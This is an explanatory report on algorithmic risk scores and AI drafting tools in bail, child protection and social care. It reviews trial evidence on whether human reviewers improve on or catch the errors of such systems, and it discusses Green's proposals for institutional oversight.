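| | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Algorithm, detaining as many as the judge | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Algorithm, using its own threshold | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The algorithm ranks defendants slightly better than the judge, so it makes fewer errors when it detains the same number. At its own threshold it makes more errors than the judge, because most of the extra people it detains would have behaved. A researcher could truthfully report from this table that either one beats the other, depending on which threshold they used. A court that thought a missed offender was more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless detention would prefer the algorithm at its own threshold, despite its extra errors.

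A harsh threshold may not fully explain the results in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried counting each type of error as up to a hundred times worse than the other, and found no weighting at which the evidence clearly favoured the tool. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge when a needless demand for cash bail counted as at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed offender.

The trial also had only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in the child-protection study described below. If one judge in ten does better than an algorithm, the Dane County judge may have been one of them. The tools also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city had developed its algorithm using data on its own defendants and updated it several times, while the Public Safety Assessment is a general tool that many places use. The analysis covered only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

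Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer from the null result that the technology is "far from having a transformative impact on criminal justice". Their wider review supports this better than the trial does, because the trial tested one judge's response to one tool and cannot show what a better tool would do for other judges. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, for example, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk assessment, although more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

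### Fewer injured children in Colorado

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could open a score much like Douglas County's, based on the family's history but not on the new allegation. They opened it in at least 73 per cent of these cases.

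Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by what later happened to the children, using statewide hospital records. These records cover children whether or not the county investigated them, so neither group's outcomes are missing the way detained defendants' outcomes are. Hospitals also record injuries independently of the child-protection agency.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions with an injury. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29 per cent. The current estimate is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.068), and the true effect could plausibly range from a 43 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase. An index that combines injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six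 measures moved in the right direction.

The largest effect was on the worst cases, with the share of children in the top 1 per cent of the harm index falling by 60 per cent. This result is statistically strong (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not specified it before the trial, and it concerns few children. They found no detectable change in new referrals or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. The trial provides reasonable evidence that the score helped, but it does not reliably estimate how much.

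### How the teams used the score

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the tool. They were no more likely to investigate a high-scoring child when they could see the score, so the score did not help by directing more investigations to those children.

Instead, the teams seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. The best evidence comes from the children they dismissed, whom the county did not investigate in either group. Random assignment made the two groups of children alike at the start, so if dismissed children fared better in the group with the tool, the teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. These children did fare better, by 0.06 standard deviations of the harm index, although the evidence is again borderline. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the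 team had seen the score, against 6 per cent otherwise.

The difference was especially large at the top of the scale. Dismissed children with a score of 20 went on to suffer almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average in the group without the tool, but only 0.1 more in the group with it. Teams with the tool still dismissed many children with a score of 20, but apparently different ones.

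Notes from the meetings hint at how this happened. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's past freed workers to think about what had changed. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with question marks or words like "unclear" in the notes, or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. This explanation fits the evidence, but word counts are a crude measure of what people were thinking, and the researchers could not rule out that merely seeing any score reminded teams to take the family's history seriously.

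### Would the algorithm have done as well by itself?

Under Colorado law, the researchers could not let the algorithm decide alone. Whatever the score, the county must investigate some allegations and may not investigate a family without an allegation that meets the legal standard.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. For children whom the workers had investigated but the algorithm would have dismissed, they assumed that dismissal would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom the workers had dismissed but the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

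Under realistic assumptions, teams with the tool did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good support for the paper's conclusion that people and algorithm together outperform people alone, but not for its conclusion that they outperform the algorithm alone. Because the assumptions favour the algorithm, the combination's true advantage over it is probably larger than estimated, but the trial cannot establish this.

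The researchers also considered whether the county should automatically investigate the children with the highest scores, and found little to gain. Once teams had the tool, the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate fared about as well as the average child in the group without it. A mandatory rule would therefore mostly have added investigations of children who were doing no worse than others.

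### Uncertain effects on equality

In the group without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. If the estimate is right, the score corrected a serious inequality by showing teams that these families had little history of concern.

But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison included as few as 23 of them. Across all scores, the tool reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant either. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result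 for the four gaps together, which the researchers later traced to an error in their use of the statistical software.

Grimon and Mills have stronger evidence about the algorithm alone. Following its scores strictly would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without any tool.

Evidence from Allegheny County is consistent with this, although it does not come from a randomised trial. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used the introduction of the county's screening tool to study racial disparities. Grimon and Mills report that an earlier version of this work found smaller disparities in the agency's interventions once staff had the tool.

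### A second trial with a different pattern

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation of a risk score in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. The evaluation covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

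Officials in Northampton County acted more often when the score was high, unlike the Colorado teams. This may be because the two groups were making different kinds of decisions. The Colorado teams were choosing whom to investigate based on a new allegation that was not in the model's data, and the law dictated some of those choices. Supervisors who decide who gets closer scrutiny or services have other options, and a high score may be a more direct reason to use them.

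The fall in referrals is also harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because a referral happens only if somebody notices a child and reports what they see. Grimon and Mills found that new referrals in Colorado did not fall detectably even though hospital admissions did, and they argue that referrals are a noisy measure of a child's welfare. Foster care could reduce referrals simply because the child no longer lives with the parents people used to report. Foster care is also a severe intervention, so a county would want to know whether the additional placements were good for the children. Still, in both trials, officials who kept the final decision made some use of a score, and at least one later outcome improved.

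### Why people added something in one place and not another

The most obvious explanation for the Colorado result is that the workers had information the model lacked, because they knew what the caller had said that week. The county had also trained them on what the model lacked, so they knew exactly what was missing. Grimon and Mills cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and algorithms combine well when the people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where they have the advantage.

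But bail judges had private information as well, and most of them used it badly. A telephone number is private information in this sense but does little to predict whether a defendant will come to court, whereas a new allegation that a child has burns is what the team has to assess. So an agency should ask how strongly the extra facts bear on the outcome, and whether officials can tell the important ones from the rest. To check, it could do as Angelova and colleagues did and train a model to imitate its officials from the recorded facts, then see whether the officials do better than the model.

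The choice of outcome also helps to explain why the Colorado workers look better than the judges. The bail algorithm predicted misconduct, and the researchers judged everybody by misconduct. This was fair because the law allowed the judges to consider nothing else, but it gave them no credit for pursuing any other aim. In Colorado the model predicted removal from home, and the researchers looked at injuries. Workers who cared about injuries could therefore improve on the score even if they were no better than the model at predicting removals. An algorithm that predicted injuries directly might have compared better with the workers.

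Risk also differs from the benefit of acting. A detained defendant can hardly miss court or commit a crime in the city, so detaining the riskiest people prevents the most misconduct, and a ranking by risk is almost a ranking by benefit. An investigation, however, may do little for a child at high risk. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already visits every week, and another investigation would prevent only one in twenty such harms, reducing the risk by 2 percentage points. A second child has a 10 per cent chance of harm and no contact with the agency, and an investigation would prevent half of such harms, reducing the risk by 5 points. The office should visit the second child first, although the first has the higher score.

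Colorado's teams may have reasoned in this way. Thirty per cent of the highest-scoring children had had an investigation in the year before the referral. Grimon and Mills think that the workers considered how much another one would help, but they could not observe this directly. If they are right, a model that predicted the benefit of an investigation might do part of what the workers did. Such a model is hard to build because its developers would need to know what happens to similar children with and without an investigation.

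Group discussion may have helped too. The Colorado workers decided in teams that had to be unanimous, while the bail judges decided alone. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved some measures of equality more in larger teams, but they could not detect a difference in harm to children, and the county had not assigned team size at random. Discussion is not sufficient, though. The teams in Douglas County also decided together, with a similar model and the same kind of private information, but Eiermann and colleagues could identify only two decisions in 207 that the score had changed.

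The teams in the two Colorado counties saw the score at different times. In Douglas County, they saw it after reaching a provisional decision. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, they opened it after hearing the allegation but before most of the discussion, when it could still influence their questions. This might explain why the Douglas County transcripts contain so few visible effects while children in the other county had fewer injuries, although the Douglas County sample was also much smaller. An agency could test this by randomly varying whether its teams open the score before or after reaching a provisional decision.

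## Does human review catch the system's errors?

In human review, an official checks a system's output in a single case, before or after it takes effect. Agencies often present this as a safeguard, assuming that the official will notice when the system is wrong. The child-protection trials tested a different question, whether workers decide better with a score than without one. A reviewer has to identify the wrong outputs without changing the correct ones.

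It is not always clear what counts as an error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, which have a correct answer that people could in principle find, from prognostic tasks, which concern what will happen. If a system miscalculates a claimant's income, a reviewer can find the right figure in the file. But if a system estimates a 10 per cent risk that a child will come to harm, and the child does, the estimate may still have been right. A reviewer can detect errors in a forecast only indirectly, for example by noticing that it relied on a false record or left out something important.

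### When review adds errors

Even where the right answer is clear, human review can add more errors than it removes. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones (200) but overturns 3 per cent of the right ones (285), so the number of errors rises from 500 to 585.

| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
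|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reviewer overturns | 200 | 285 |
| Reviewer accepts | 300 | 9,215 |

The reviewer corrects 200 of the system's 500 errors but overturns 285 right recommendations, so the agency ends up with 585 errors. She is 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but she still adds more errors than she removes because there are 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

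Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

To remove more errors than she adds, with the other numbers unchanged, she would have to correct more than 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations or overturn fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the right ones. Her review would also reduce errors if the system were worse. If 10 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, she would remove 400 errors and add 270. The break-even point is an error rate of about 7 per cent, so an agency that improves its system can make review harmful even if the reviewer performs as before.

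The agency could also send her only the doubtful cases. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 recommendations that contain 250 of the 500 errors. If her rates stay the same, she removes 100 errors and adds about 23.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer checks only refusals of benefit, each error she removes is a wrongful refusal and each one she adds is a mistaken payment. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a mistaken payment, and many people would think it is.

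### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject output that deserves more trust. In the calculation, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

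People show automation bias with AI tools as they did with older systems in aviation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are. In one experiment the report cites, *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

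Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Another figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing a technical distinction between ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. An official who checks benefit decisions might notice a mistyped income but miss a misapplied regulation. The second error is more dangerous because the system repeats it in every similar case.

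Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The extra work made them accept more wrong figures, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites as evidence of automation bias, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other half, and the researchers found no difference in their fuller statistical model.

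Agencies that require officials to justify an override in writing impose a similar burden. The requirement could reduce errors when most recommendations are right. If it lowered the invented reviewer's override rate from 40 to 35 per cent for wrong recommendations and from 3 to 2 per cent for right ones, she would remove 175 errors and add 190. Review would still do slight harm, but much less than before.

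Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. Choosing reviewers for their scepticism would be risky, because the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This did little to lower their accuracy in an experiment where more than half of the figures were wrong, but it would lower accuracy more in an agency where 5 per cent were wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

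Beck and colleagues did not know what each participant would have answered without the AI, but an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded this. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the line 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560), but this understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a right answer, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

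*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with people from the United States Military Academy and the general public. Participants made their own identification before they received advice. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 9.0 per cent of the time in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An agency that worries only about officials trusting the system too much could therefore overlook the larger source of errors.

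It is uncertain how far such results apply to officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing tasks unlike their jobs. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. This may be because professionals check more carefully when the work matters to them, or because they know more about the subject.

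### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also accept some errors more readily than others. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people relied on an AI more when it supported what they already believed. These include a series of Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc.

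In the Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of special deference to machines. The design could not rule out that people give too much weight to advice of any kind.

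In a second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade, but civil servants may also never have been as prone to this bias as the earlier participants.

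Gaudeul and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminated. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

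About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest received grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

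Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model they had tended to favour women. With the generic model they favoured men, and with the fair model they favoured neither sex. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. When the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. But even this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, so people can distrust a system in general and still be swayed by its bias.

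They also had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory advice. In the researchers' tests, the generic model was about 91 per cent accurate and the fair one about 85 per cent. Most participants would have earned more by following whichever model they had. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This seems right for reviewers with these incentives. An agency that wants its officials to block discriminatory recommendations would need to tell them so and stop rewarding them for agreement or speed.

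### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. This fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how staff made decisions when scores were wrong, a situation they could not ethically have arranged. They later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions on 11,802 referrals.

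The tool then labelled the highest-risk referrals as "mandatory" investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals with this label, but 57 per cent of those that had it only because of the wrong score.

Staff responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. After these investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised families who needed help.

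Once they had the tool, the staff investigated 71 per cent of the referrals whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58 per cent before, so they were not simply ignoring it.

This is the best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors in real work, but the errors were unusually easy to catch. Staff could open the same records the tool used and see a history the score had missed. They would find it much harder to notice a correctly calculated score that was misleading because the model had learned a pattern that did not apply to the family. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled referrals, although some of these may have needed investigating for other reasons.

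De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not develop this skill. The tool also showed its scores without explaining them. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the records.

Cheng and colleagues first reported that Allegheny County's staff reduced racial disparities. After the county sent the team corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. In referrals where staff had discretion, the county would have investigated 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children if it had followed the tool alone, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2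 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison is with full automation, which the county never adopted. The gap was 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so disparities hardly changed in practice. The staff prevented an increase that full automation would have caused.

The corrected data also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 51.0 per cent accurate and staff using the tool were 46.5 per cent accurate. In the second, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was better. They also doubt that accuracy is a fair test, because it measures how well staff predicted the tool's target, which staff were not trying to predict. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the staff's decisions were less unequal than the tool's, but not that they were more often right.

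### Green's case against relying on review

Many governments require human review without having tested it. Green surveyed 41 official texts that call for such review, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and sorted them by what they require.

| Requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can satisfy the rule by adding an official who approves everything. |
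| Leave the official discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations. |
| Make human involvement "meaningful" | 7 | The documents do not define the term, and what they suggest does not reliably improve decisions. |

Documents that call for "meaningful" involvement generally say officials should be able to override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that none of this is a dependable remedy. Officials can often override the system already. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

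Catching an algorithm's errors is difficult partly because an agency usually adopts the algorithm expecting it to predict better than staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Judging that can be harder for them than making the prediction themselves.

Green also criticizes human review for making bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

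Review also makes it easy to blame the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man after their facial recognition system misidentified him. The chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who had chosen to use such a system, bore more responsibility than the investigators.

Green accepts that careful design could improve review, but argues that even perfect review would not justify every system. An official who corrected all of a surveillance tool's mistakes would make the surveillance more accurate, but people who think the police should not be carrying it out would still have reason to object.

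Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which means controlling whether and how an agency uses a system. The agency would first have to justify the system in writing. It would show that using the system does not violate fundamental rights and assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, officials should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

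An agency that plans to combine the two would have to test the combination before using it, first on members of the public in a laboratory and then on the officials who would do the work. It would also need a plan to monitor them afterwards. It would have to publish the tests and the plan, and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only if the council approves it after a public meeting.

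It now looks too sweeping to say, as Green did in 2022, that the "vast majority" of research suggests people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. Green acknowledged the Allegheny County study as an exception, and Grimon and Mills have since found fewer injuries among children whose caseworkers saw a score. Their trial did not test whether the caseworkers noticed wrong scores, but an agency deciding whether to adopt a tool would care more about the injuries.

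This objection weakens the criticism more than it weakens the proposal. Officials improved decisions in some places, but in others, such as the mid-Atlantic bail courts, most of them made decisions worse. An agency cannot tell in advance which group its own staff will resemble, so requiring a test makes sense. Colorado's trial provided the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to have, except that it came from real cases.

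Two parts of Green's proposal are weaker. Laboratory tests with members of the public could mislead, since automation bias seems to be stronger in people who have no stake in the task. A small randomised trial with officials would be more informative, though it would expose real people to an unproven system. Green would also leave officials to decide alone when the evidence is unclear, which protects people from a bad algorithm but not from bad unaided decisions, which agencies seldom have to justify in the same way. A fair test would compare the official alone, the system alone and the two together, wherever the law allows it.

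### How an agency can test its reviewers

An agency can begin by having officials record their own judgement before they see the system's output. When the agency later establishes the right answer, it can count how often the output corrected a mistake and how often it caused one, as the pathology researchers did. Without the earlier judgement, the 38 mistakes that the AI caused would have looked like the experts' own.

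Recording a judgement before seeing the algorithm's output takes time and may change the decision. Green cites experiments in which doing so helped people use an algorithm better, but it may also make officials reluctant to change their minds, as may have happened in Douglas County. The agency could therefore begin with a random sample of cases.

A more direct test is to plant known errors. Supervisors prepare files with wrong recommendations, mix them with ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which files are tests, and the agency must make sure that no planted error reaches a real claimant. The files should contain several kinds of error, since a reviewer who catches every mistyped date may still miss a misapplied rule. Errors should also be about as rare as in ordinary work, because people who expect half the recommendations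 to be wrong will check them differently.

Planted errors measure only *c*. To measure *f*, the agency also needs recommendations it knows are correct, and many more of them. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted errors, her true *c* is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. If she overturns 30 of 1,000 correct recommendations, her true *f* is probably between about 2 and 4 per cent. In the invented example, review did harm if *f* was above about 2.1 per cent, so even 1,000 correct recommendations would leave some doubt about whether it did.

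For real cases, an agency can ask another official to decide a sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the earlier decision. Hiding both is important. Beck and colleagues warn that when several people have seen the same suggestion, its influence on all of them can produce agreement that makes their work look better than it is. If the reviewed decisions are usually closer to the recommendations than the blind ones are, the system is probably swaying the reviewers. This does not prove that the reviewers are wrong, since the system may have drawn their attention to something the second official missed. A panel with the full file would have to judge who was right in a sample of the disagreements.

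The agency should record each override's direction, the official's reason and, where possible, what happened afterwards. Green recommends checking these logs for racial disparities. The number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of review, although some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. The invented reviewer overrides 485 recommendations, or nearly 5 per cent, but only 41 per cent of her overrides are correct. Overriding a random 5 per cent of cases to meet a quota would remove 25 errors and add 475.

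Time per case is easier to record than any of this, but less informative. An official who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds has not reviewed a file that takes ten minutes to read, but a longer time would not show that she had. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and they spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right.

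If the tests show that reviewers catch too few errors, the agency can give them more time or better access to the records. If reviewers overturn too many correct recommendations, the agency can limit review to doubtful cases or require a second official to confirm each override. It should then repeat the tests. It should also repeat them whenever the supplier updates the system, because a change in the system's error rate can alter the results even if the reviewers work as before.

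## When the system writes the case notes or the draft decision

A reviewer who doubts a score can check it against the case file, but this is harder when software has written part of the file. A language model learns from large amounts of text and can then write new text on request. Agencies now use these models to record interviews, summarise files, and draft assessments and letters. An official who was given a score still had to gather the facts and write the reasons, and both tasks made her think about the case. With a language model, she may do little of either and mainly correct the model's text.

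The tools have spread quickly. More than 12,000 probation officers in England and Wales have access to a tool that summarised over 1.5 million meetings in its first year or so, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025.

### From the visit to the signed letter

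Suppose a council's social worker visits an 81-year-old widower who has asked for help at home. Her phone records the conversation. Software then uses the recording and his file to produce a transcript, a case note, a summary of his history, a draft assessment and a letter refusing help.

He winces as he tells her "I manage the stairs", but the transcript records only his words. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles on similar tools in medicine, which found that the tools can miss facial expressions. Transcripts can also get words wrong. Coram (2025) reports transcript accuracy of over 96 per cent in a pilot in Kingston. An hour's conversation may run to 9,000 words, so if that figure counts words, up to 360 could be wrong. Most such errors would be harmless, but one might change "can't" to "can" in "I can't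 get to the toilet at night". Anyone who has the transcript but not the recording would have no reason to suspect the error.

The model then writes the case note, which means choosing what matters. It may leave out the trouble at night because he mentioned it only once, while talking about his late wife. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, did 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the results in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar. Some notes included the weather or somebody's pets when what mattered was that a child's parents were having intense arguments. One included suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed them before filing the note.

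Changes of emphasis are harder to notice. "I don't want to be a nuisance" might become "He declined further support". A hurried social worker's note often has obvious gaps that a colleague can ask about, but the model's note reads smoothly even when something is missing.

When the model condenses six years of records into a page, it may leave out a fall that a neighbour reported. It may also repeat earlier mistakes. If the new note wrongly records that the man manages the stairs, the summary will repeat it, and a manager will find two documents that agree without realising that one came from the other. In the draft assessment, "he says he manages the stairs" easily turns into "he is able to manage the stairs", and the council records a proud man's claim as its own finding. The letter then gives that finding as the reason for refusing help.

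The social worker may catch all of this because she was in the room, but her manager and the colleague who takes over the case next year were not. The widower could correct the note at once, but only if the council shows it to him.

Records that people write unaided have many of the same faults. Coram reports that social workers traditionally take few notes during a visit, to avoid spoiling the conversation, and finish their reports late. Parker accepts that a model's output may be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. But a social worker can usually explain what she meant by a misleading sentence she wrote herself, while she may not remember reading one she only approved.

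### Reasons that led to the decision

The refusal letter could be identical however the social worker reached her decision. She may have concluded from the visit that the widower could cope, and then asked the model to put her reasons into a letter. Or she may have refused because the budget was nearly spent, or because the model proposed it, and then let the model find reasons in the file.

They differ in what would happen if the stated reason proved false. If she refused because she believed the widower could climb the stairs, proof that he can't should change her mind. If the model added that reason after she had decided, she would still refuse and look for another reason. The widower could then spend months disproving a claim that had not affected her decision.

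Officials wrote reasons after the fact long before language models, like the bail judges who cited risk scores to justify harsher conditions. But writing them took some effort, and an official who struggled to write a convincing refusal might begin to doubt that she should refuse. A language model largely removes this check, because it can write a fluent letter for either result from almost any file that isn't one-sided. An agency can test this by asking the model for the best letter granting help from the same file. If that letter is as persuasive as the refusal, the quality of the refusal letter is no evidence that the decision was right.

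Asking the model why it proposed a refusal does not solve the problem, because its answer is also generated text and may not describe how it produced the proposal.

A simple safeguard is for the official to write down her decision and main reasons in a few lines before she sees a draft, and for the agency to keep this note. The model can then improve the wording, and a later reader can check whether it also added a reason she did not have before. This would help an official who found the draft convincing, but it would not stop one determined to hide her real reasons.

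### Following a case through thousands of notes

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on records from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary. Its caseworkers write a service plan for most families, with activities such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers gave the model each case note and asked whether the note showed progress on an activity, or work towards one. Moon labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand, and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones.

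The model agreed with Moon on 80 per cent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 per cent in the longer ones. Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for cases of about eight months to a year, and 0.47 for the longest. The decline came mainly from false positives. In the cases of eight months to a year, the model found progress in 47 per cent of the notes where Moon had found none, so a caseworker who relied on it might think a family was improving when it wasn't.

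These figures are weak evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, because it could run on a local computer, so the confidential notes never had to leave it. The model failed to recognise that a hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" referred to mental health care, which a current model probably would. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model often could not tell which parent a note was about.

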